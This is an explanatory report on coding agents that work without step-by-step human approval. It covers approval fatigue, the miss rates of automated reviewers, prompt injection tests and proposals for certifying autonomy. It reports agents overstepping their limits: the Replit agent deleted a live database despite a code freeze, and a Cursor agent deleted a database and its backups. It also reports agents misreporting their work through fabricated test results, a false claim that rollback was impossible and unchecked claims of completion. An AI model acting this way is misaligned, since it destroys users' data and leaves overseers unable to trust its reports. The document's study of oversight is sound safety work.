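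## Coding agents that act without step-by-step approval

In Utah, the state has a say in when physicians stop approving each prescription, but software developers can usually stop approving an AI agent's actions by changing a setting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would approve or block most actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in new sessions on individual and team plans, so many developers no longer have to change the setting themselves.

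### What the person at the keyboard did

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software. It works in a loop. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The model outputs a request to search the project for the login code, and a program on the developer's computer runs the search and returns the result. The model then requests an edit, then a run of the tests, then another edit if a test fails. The loop ends when the model outputs a question or a message that the work is finished.

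Originally, Claude Code showed an approval prompt before each edit or command, and the developer read the proposed action and approved or refused it. The model already did the routine coding, while the developer noticed faults, undid bad changes and was responsible for the finished product.

Developers often reread the whole change before releasing it. The essay *Tech History* describes a scale of automation for this job. At level 2, a person reads every changed line before release. At level 3, the person relies on automated tests and only checks that the new feature works.

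### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and the company's August figure was 97 percent.

Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a job. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety, but they show that people read a proposal that arrives once and describes the whole job. Prompts for single actions can arrive hundreds of times a day, and reading 200 of them properly, at half a minute each, would take 100 minutes.

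Anthropic also tested how well people review approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

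The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own customers' data might do better. The decline during a session may also partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since those who approved everything quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that replaces the prompts. Even so, real developers would have to catch such commands several times as often as the testers did to catch even half of them.

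Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. According to the same article, 62 percent had at some point turned off the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Like the elevator emergency switches that stayed on for weeks, these settings removed a protection because it kept interrupting people. Without an automated reviewer, these users' agents would often have acted with no review.

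Mitchell and colleagues explain why telling people to concentrate is unlikely to help. The user of a coding agent has to both finish the work and supervise the agent, and approving a prompt immediately moves the work forward. To judge one command properly, the user has to remember the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the state of the project. Experienced developers take shortcuts instead. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

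Mitchell and colleagues want developers of agents to add pauses at important moments and to design displays that help users catch up on what has happened. They want employers to rotate supervisors and keep their skills in use. The tester study suggests that these measures would need to improve supervision a lot, but it measured only the existing kind of prompt, so it is not evidence against better ones.

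### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users let coding agents act without approving each step more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

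Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). The reasons for the interruptions support this only in part. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in another 17 percent the agent was slow or doing too much. Users were steering the work, but these figures do not measure how many of them would have caught a dangerous command.

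A coding agent is also hard to watch for long. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who does other work during a 45-minute turn is out of the loop. Some companies plan for agents to work unsupervised. Anthropic describes research agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, that work overnight and leave finished changes for engineers to review in the morning.

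The agent can also stop and ask for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did so more often than people interrupted it. As with a driverless car that calls a remote assistant, asking helps only when the software detects its own uncertainty.

### Five layers that take over

No single mechanism replaces the developer who read each prompt. Companies combine several, and each has gaps.

| Layer | Operator function it covers | What it leaves open |
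|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | Routine control: allowing harmless steps | Anything not on the list |
| Isolated workspace | Recovery: keeps the damage small | Work that needs live systems |
| Automated tests | Noticing faults in the code | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Second model as reviewer | Noticing dangerous actions before they happen | Actions that wrongly appear authorised, and bad design |
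| Backups and rollback | Recovery: restoring what was lost | Leaked data, and backups that the agent can delete |

**Permitted actions.** Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that run without review because they cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Edits inside the project folder also run without review because the developer can inspect and undo each one through version control. Users can add their own rules, but the automated mode suspends any that would allow almost any command.

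A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. It is the closest software equivalent of an interlock, because it works even if nobody notices the agent's mistake. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. The isolation also breaks when a task needs the network or the rest of the computer.

A coding agent can check its work by running automated tests, which isn't possible for a business plan or a prescription. *Tech History* describes how Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, came to rely on this. In February 2026 he still wanted a person to look at the code. A month later, Anthropic released a feature in which a team of agents reviews each proposed change, because human reviews had become the bottleneck. By June, Cherny said he had not written code by hand for eight months. However, if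 the same agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can get past both, as happened with the Yokohama train's protections.

If the first two layers do not settle whether an action is allowed, Claude Code has a second model review it. A fast filter first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower stage reasons about it and decides whether to block it. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the decision.

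The reviewer has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. The automated mode is meant to block this, because the user never named that job.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking a person for approval, or stops if nobody is available. Stopping is a good safe state for most coding work, since a half-finished edit in a project folder harms nobody, but it is a poor one halfway through a change to a live database.

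Rollback returns a project to an earlier saved state. It can undo mistakes that every other safeguard missed, as long as that state exists and the agent cannot damage it.

None of the five layers can be held accountable for the outcome. Anthropic still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers use.

### How often the automated reviewer is wrong

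A reviewer can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. How often it misses dangerous actions depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
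| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous situations | 81% |

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside test of an early version that produced the 81 percent miss rate. The test used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so this figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. The 52 real cases are the most realistic test but also the smallest. The reviewer missed about nine of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

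The company could have chosen a lower miss rate by using the fast filter alone, which missed only 6.6 percent of the real cases. But that filter also blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, or 850 in every 10,000. Adding the slower stage reduces those false alarms to 40 but lets more dangerous actions through. This choice is defensible because users who face constant false alarms are likely to turn the reviewer off, but it leaves users who would have tolerated them with a higher miss rate.

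The tester study suggests that keeping a person alongside the automated reviewer would add little safety. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943. The testers also caught a smaller share of the commands that the reviewer missed (5 percent) than of those it blocked (15 percent), probably because some commands are hard for both to recognise.

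These results compare the reviewer with the average user. Anthropic concedes that the automated mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

The reviewer also has to handle prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks, ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in automated mode. This rules out a success rate above about 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts count as independent, but the limit rises to about 4 percent if only the 72 different attacks count as independent. The reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded with the permission checks bypassed.

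### The Replit database deletion

Most of the layers were missing in a July 2025 accident. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the application's live database. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent listed the losses as records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

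Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had written that no more changes should be made without explicit permission. This instruction was part of the text the model received, but nothing else enforced it, and the agent still had write access to the live database.

Replit's design made it difficult to narrow an agent's permissions because it did not separate development data from live customer data. Until then, each application used a single database for both, according to a Replit announcement collected by PulseAugur. An agent that needed a database to test new code therefore worked on the one with live customer data.

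The tests did not help reveal the problem. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, records that the agent reportedly also fabricated test results and data. A test result is a useful check only if it comes directly from the test rather than from the agent's account of it.

The data was recoverable, although the agent wrote that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and LatestLY quotes him as posting that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. According to SaaStr, Replit's documentation already covered rollback, but the agent had no access to the part on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. A person both noticed the fault and recovered the data.

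Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within 72 hours he announced several changes:

- Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.
- It would improve its rollback system.
- A new planning mode would let users discuss ideas with the agent without any risk of it changing the code.

Separating the development database from the live one matters most, because this protection does not depend on whether the model follows an instruction. According to Replit's current documentation, the two databases run on different infrastructure. Some risk remains because developers still have to publish their changes to the live database, and the documentation warns that some changes can cause data loss without careful planning.

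Backups need the same separation. In 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its volume-level backups with a single request to the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published online by lifeof_jer. Nobody watching the screen could have intervened in time. The account gives one side of a dispute with two suppliers. According to that account, the agent's access to the database also covered its backups.

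### Whether agents check one another well

Developers increasingly divide large jobs among several agents, which could in principle catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

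The study compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent split the work among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two weakest.

The researchers then added reviewers. They tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone. They repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with the newer models.

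Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent in a team kept to its own part of the program, and teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data. They therefore found fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the ones they did find. The gap fell to about 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility was also a problem among the companies that built the Yokohama train.

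The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the complete program and authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Teams that did both scored about 32 points higher than ordinary teams and slightly higher than single agents.

A second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, produced smaller gaps of 3 to 17 points. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, which suggests that a team's behaviour on one job does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. The best remedy still left one model 8 points short, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. The study tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks designed to make safety and profit conflict. The gap may well be smaller in ordinary projects, where the goals are compatible.

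Claude Code's automated reviewer avoids part of this problem because it has one narrow job and can block actions. It also checks the tasks that agents hand to one another, since an agent could otherwise mistake another agent's idea for the user's instruction. But it reviews only actions, not the finished product, so it could allow a series of harmless commands in the sepsis project that produced a program that sent dying patients home.

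### Success rates and harm rates

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each OpenAI researcher's agents, often several at once, ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October 2026.

OpenAI also estimated how often its agents completed the research tasks handed to them without anyone stepping in.

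| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI notes that part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

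None of these figures measures harm. An agent can fail harmlessly by giving up or writing code that does not run, and it can finish a task but delete something valuable along the way. Suppose one agent completes 46 percent of its tasks and causes serious harm in one task out of 100,000, while a second completes 90 percent and causes serious harm in one out of 1,000. The second agent would rank well ahead on success rate, even though it causes serious harm 100 times as often.

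Rare harms also add up quickly at this level of use. If 1,000 researchers each ran 5.7 agent workdays a day, an accident that happened once in 10,000 agent workdays would happen about every two days.

There is little public evidence on how often agents cause harm. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions, most of them presumably intended. A model classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see what happened afterwards.

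The closest estimate of a harm rate comes from Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 (a fully reversible change) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in automated mode involved harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for.

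The comparison favours the automated reviewer, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary session ends in serious harm, because flagged sessions are a small and unusual group. That estimate would require a very large random sample of all sessions. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000, for example, would take about 300,000 sessions with no serious harm.

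Success rates are a poor measure of danger, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. Its agents' success rates generally rose from January to July. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down its model-training service, which it later restored with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

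## Proposals for certifying unattended AI agents

No outside body has to approve a coding agent before a developer leaves it working overnight, unlike an elevator, which a city inspector had to certify before passengers could ride in it. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certifying how much autonomy an agent may have. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes granting an agent more freedom as its recorded work improves and withdrawing it if the work gets worse. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes checking each piece of software an agent produces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the safety case to AI systems as a whole.

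| Proposal | What it covers | Who or what decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The highest level of autonomy an agent may have | An outside certifier | The developer's argument and the certifier's private tests |
| Khan and K S | An agent's level for one class of task | A scorecard with preset thresholds | Records of the agent's work and test results |
| Sion and April | One version of a program | A person, after a separate AI has tested it | Tests based on the specification and on the code |
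| Lee and colleagues | A system in a stated context | A government body or accredited third party | A safety case that the owner keeps up to date |

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. They name their five levels after the user's role at each.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
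|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked and suggests steps | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the agent's work or takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for advice | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses, and supplies passwords |
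| 5 | Observer | Does everything alone | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than usual and covers only someone who directs the work step by step. At level 4, the user is in the loop for only a few actions.

Developers choose an agent's level separately from its capability. They can make a highly capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple agent with only a calculator run all day unsupervised. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it could be justified in closed test environments, and in tasks so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

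### Autonomy certificates

An autonomy certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. The certifier could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would give the certifier a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent stays at or below that level. The certifier would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a new version.

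A change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent given a new tool that can alter a database may need to ask for approval in new situations. The developer would have to apply again, although the certifier could process a minor update quickly. This is stricter than California's rule for driverless cars, which usually lets a company replace the driving software without a new permit.

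To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation":

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who only approves or refuses its requests, as at level 4.
3. The user gives more help in each further round until the agent reaches the success rate. The help it needed determines its level.

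This test measures how little help an agent needs. Like OpenAI's figures for completed tasks, it does not measure harm. It also does not show that the agent will always stop and ask when it should, though the certificate is meant to guarantee that the agent stays within its level of autonomy. A certifier could probably check that limit more easily if software outside the model enforced it, for example by withholding the password to a live database until a person approves.

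### Evidence gates and automatic demotion

Khan and K S, who work at Intel, studied how often coding agents check their own work. They built a prototype called Soei that records an agent's actions separately from what the agent reports about them. They ran it on the logs of 45 sessions in which one developer used an agent between April and October 2026.

In 893 stretches of work, the agent changed code before returning control to the developer. After correcting for errors in their method, Khan and K S estimate that 23.4 percent of these stretches ended with no check after the last edit (95 percent confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7). The agent also marked 322 items on its to-do list as complete after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8 percent), it ran no check in between.

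The true rate of unchecked work could be higher or lower than the measured rate. Soei could not see tests the developer ran outside the agent, so some of the "unchecked" work may have been checked. But the prototype recorded only that a check had run, so a failed test counted as proof. The data also come from a single developer, so they are weak evidence about other developers' habits.

Khan and K S use these measurements to propose five levels, numbered differently from Feng and colleagues', each with a gate of evidence.

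| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | None |
| 1 | Edit files, with a person approving | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unchecked work |
| 2 | Hand back finished edits without approval of each step | A check or a warning flag for every claim of completion, few unchecked edits, and no passwords in the records |
| 3 | Run several agents that build on one another's work | A record of which agent produced each version of a file, and checks behind at least 95 percent of completion claims |
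| 4 | Merge and release code within set rules | Signed records of origin, results tested against known answers, and a history that can be replayed |

In the developer's logs, only 42.2 percent of completion claims had a check behind them, far below the 95 percent proposed for level 3.

An agent's level would apply only to a particular class of task. If a measure crossed its threshold in new tests or live use, for example because a model update led to more unchecked edits, the agent would automatically drop to a lower level. Nobody would have to argue for the demotion under deadline pressure. Feng and colleagues' certificate, by contrast, lapses when the agent changes, before anyone knows whether it has got worse. The two rules would work well together, because an agent's performance can decline without an announced change.

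Automatic demotion suits problems that occur often enough to measure. It would give little warning of an accident that happens once in 100,000 tasks, unless a measure of more frequent events worsened first. It is still only a proposal, because Soei observes agents but cannot restrict them.

### Why an agent's own tests are not enough

The checks in Khan and K S's study were mostly the agent's own. Sion and April argue that such tests should never count as evidence for releasing software, for three reasons. An agent that works until its tests pass may satisfy the tests without doing what the user wanted. It may misread the specification and then write code and tests that share the mistake. Even if the code is correct, the tests cover only what the agent thought of, so a later change could break something without any test failing.

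Sion and April's experiment used three small programs, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. A builder agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and its own tests. A separate verifier, which did not see the builder's conversation or tests, wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The researchers repeated this five times for each program. To compare the tests, they ran them on versions of the programs with 46 planted faults.

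| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Correct programs blocked at first | Correct programs blocked after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Separate verifier, same model | 95.4% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Separate verifier, GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The same-model verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, and the two did equally well on the other 34. Sion and April registered this comparison in advance, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance. For example, the documents program uses an identifier to recognise repeated payment requests, so that nobody pays twice. The identifier should be tied to the user. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the identifier to a single login session. On the loans program, however, the builder and the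 same-model verifier caught the same faults.

The verifier from another company caught no more than the builder did. Sion and April tried only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have written weaker tests, so using a different model could still be useful.

The independent tests also blocked correct programs. Most of these blocks came from a fault in the experimenters' test-running software, which called some tests incorrectly and made them fail on every program. The builder had noticed the fault and rejected the complaints. After the repair, the same-model verifier still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. When Sion and April excluded every test that also failed on a known correct version, 2 remained blocked. The tests that blocked those two required the program to accept passwords with unusual characters, but the specification didn't say whether it should.

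After the repair, only 0.7 percent of that verifier's tests failed on a correct program. But one wrong test is enough to block a release. If a program has 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Sion and April therefore leave the final decision on disputed tests to a person. That person reviews a few tests instead of every command, which may be easier to do attentively.

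All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so the experiment could not show how often the verifier would stop a bad one. It also tested only technical independence, meaning a separate context or model. Sion and April want two other kinds of independence. The builder should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier should have nothing to gain from approving the work.

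### Safety cases for agents

Good tests show that a program meets its specification, but not that the agent can safely work alone. A safety case can cover both. Lee and colleagues provide templates that divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For an agent that tests new code, the claim might be that it cannot damage customer records. The argument could be that the agent works on a separate database, and the evidence would include its access permissions and failed attempts to reach the live database.

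Lee and colleagues explain why the usual safety case fits AI poorly. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, whereas engineers design an aircraft part to a specification. Many AI tasks also have no agreed right answer to test against, so a developer may only be able to argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. Finally, an agent's owner may rent its model from another company. If that company changes the model without notice, the owner's safety case no longer describes the system in use.

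Under one proposal, owners would update the safety case after each design change or round of tests, and an outside validator would check whether it is complete and whether the safeguards still work. A shared registry would keep the approved versions. Templates for the safety case organise the argument, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Autonomy earned through performance

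In May 2026, AI companies, government institutes and academics met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting report, which sets out ten principles for managing agents. The principle on human oversight is that an agent should earn greater autonomy instead of having it by default, and that developers should relax approval requirements only when data on the agent's performance supports it. It doesn't specify how many tasks the agent must complete or what failure rate is acceptable.

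Some teams already apply this idea to one kind of action at a time. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system whose agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents can read files and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without approval, but a person approves every job before it runs. The developers would want evidence that an agent can repair and resubmit jobs reliably without human correction before letting it resubmit a job it has repaired.

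*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that some kinds of action always require a person's authorisation, however good the agent's record. It describes the present evidence as too limited to justify full autonomy for most other consequential actions.

*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) sets evidence requirements for Feng and colleagues' five roles, applied to agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis. Before an agent can prepare finished maps or reports for approval, its output must agree with that of human analysts in "shadow mode", where it does the same work but nobody uses the results. No agent has formally met even the first of the requirements. One reason is that no existing benchmark reports both how consistently an agent succeeds over repeated attempts and whether it declines tasks it cannot do.

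### What 10,000 clean tasks can show

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 unattended tasks without a destructive action, such as deleting live data. By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of destructive actions is about 3 in 10,000. If the developer then lets it do a million tasks a day, that record is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300 destructive actions a day. To lower the upper bound to one a day, the agent would need to complete about 3 million tasks without a destructive action.

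Even the limit of 300 assumes that nothing changes and that someone notices every destructive action.

| Situation | Upper limit on destructive actions, at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|
| Same model, same mix of tasks, every destructive action noticed | 300 |
| Reviewers notice only half of destructive actions | 600 |
| The developer updated the model after the first 9,000 tasks | 3,000 |
| Database changes rise from 1 to 10 percent of tasks | 3,000 |

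Only the tasks since the last update are direct evidence about the new model, as with a driverless car's miles. Those 1,000 tasks give a limit of 3 in 1,000, which is ten times higher.

A change in the mix of tasks can make the count just as unreliable, even if the agent stays the same. In the last row, 9,900 of the original tasks were routine edits and 100 changed the structure of a live database. A hundred database changes without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of 3 percent. If the agent now makes 100,000 such changes a day, at that rate 3,000 could fail each day.

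Agents have one advantage over cars here, because a developer can rerun the same 10,000 tasks on a new model in an isolated copy of the environment. This can restore much of the evidence if the copy closely resembles the live system. But the tasks come from the old workload, so rerunning them provides little information about jobs the agent has not done before.

### When old evidence stops applying

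*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) shows how much changing the model can matter in groups of agents. Three agents played a game in which they contributed resources towards a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which agent was eliminated. Chen ran the game with seven models, and changed only the rule between runs of each model.

A rule that eliminated the richest agent was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 9 percent of agents eliminated. The same rule was the least safe for four other models, and it eliminated 58 percent of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone who certified the rule with Gemini 3 Pro and then switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 would have made the system far more dangerous. The game is much simpler than real work, and Chen does not claim that its results carry over. Chen proposes that developers run similar trials on their own systems and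 repeat the certification whenever the model, prompt, rule or available resources change.

Evidence can also stop applying when only the agent's surroundings change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested in ordinary markets. During a crash, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer describe the conditions the agent is working in. Shajari's system would then reduce the agent's authority, for example by lowering its trading limit or requiring a person to approve each trade. Once the evidence applied again, the system could restore the authority, up to a ceiling the owner had set.

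The system also rejects pending actions that it approved under the earlier conditions, such as an order waiting in a queue. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it prevents harm in real markets. The mechanism also depends on someone having listed the conditions that make the evidence valid. For example, a market crash would not trigger it if nobody had included volatility in the list.

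### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The requirement would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that fixes a login page. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

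The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

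Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This leaves room for less oversight of a less risky system, but the article does not specify what evidence would justify it, such as an error rate, a number of trials or a comparison with a human. It also does not seem to allow a provider to remove oversight altogether. An agent at Feng and colleagues' level 5, whose user can only read logs or switch it off, would probably have difficulty meeting the requirement that people can override its output.

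*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance with this duty, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button, while experimenters could plant errors and count how many the overseer catches. If the overseer caught almost none, that would show the oversight was ineffective, but the law would require the provider to improve it rather than remove the person.

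*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching oversight and the Act's other requirements to how severe and how uncertain a risk is. Providers could eventually use criteria like these to decide when a monthly audit is enough, but they are not part of the law.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury expects the initiative to include methods for testing agents' performance, resilience and security, and suggests that these could later influence what buyers and regulators demand. An overview by NIST (2026) lists secure deployment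 among the priorities of the centre that runs the initiative. None of these plans sets a threshold for letting an agent act without a person's approval. Better security standards would still help, because a certifier needs to know which agent acted and what it had permission to do.

### Cost, false assurance and capture

Certification could be expensive. Feng and colleagues' evaluation takes up to five rounds per agent, and a developer might have to repeat it each time the agent gets a new model or tool. In Sion and April's experiment, the same-model verifier typically processed about 126,000 tokens (small pieces of text) for each program, in addition to the builder's work. People would also have to settle disputed tests and revise the safety case. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one.

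Much of the expense of certification is avoidable. Feng and colleagues would let certifiers handle minor updates faster, and Sion and April would demand less evidence where a failure would do less harm. Keeping good records is also inexpensive. Soei stored over five months of one developer's agent activity in about 15 megabytes. The cost is hardest to reduce for agents that do dangerous work and change often, but old evidence is also least reliable for those agents.

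Another objection is that certificates could make people trust agents too much. A buyer may take "certified for level 4" to mean that the agent is safe, when the certificate only limits how independently the agent acts. In Soei, "verified" means that a check ran after the last edit, not that the code is correct. People who see such labels may also watch the agent less closely.

The best reply is to make each certificate narrow. Sion and April would report the evidence for each requirement separately, list what remains unverified, and give no overall trust score. This would help a careful buyer, but many people will look only at whether the agent has a certificate. Making the certificate expire automatically when the model changes would protect them better than a written warning, provided the agent loses its permissions when that happens.

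Certifiers may come to serve the companies they judge, a problem economists call capture. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a lenient certifier will attract more business. Feng and colleagues would allow for-profit companies to issue certificates, so their proposal would need some protection against this. A government certifier would not compete for customers, but it might depend on the AI companies for expertise and access to their models.

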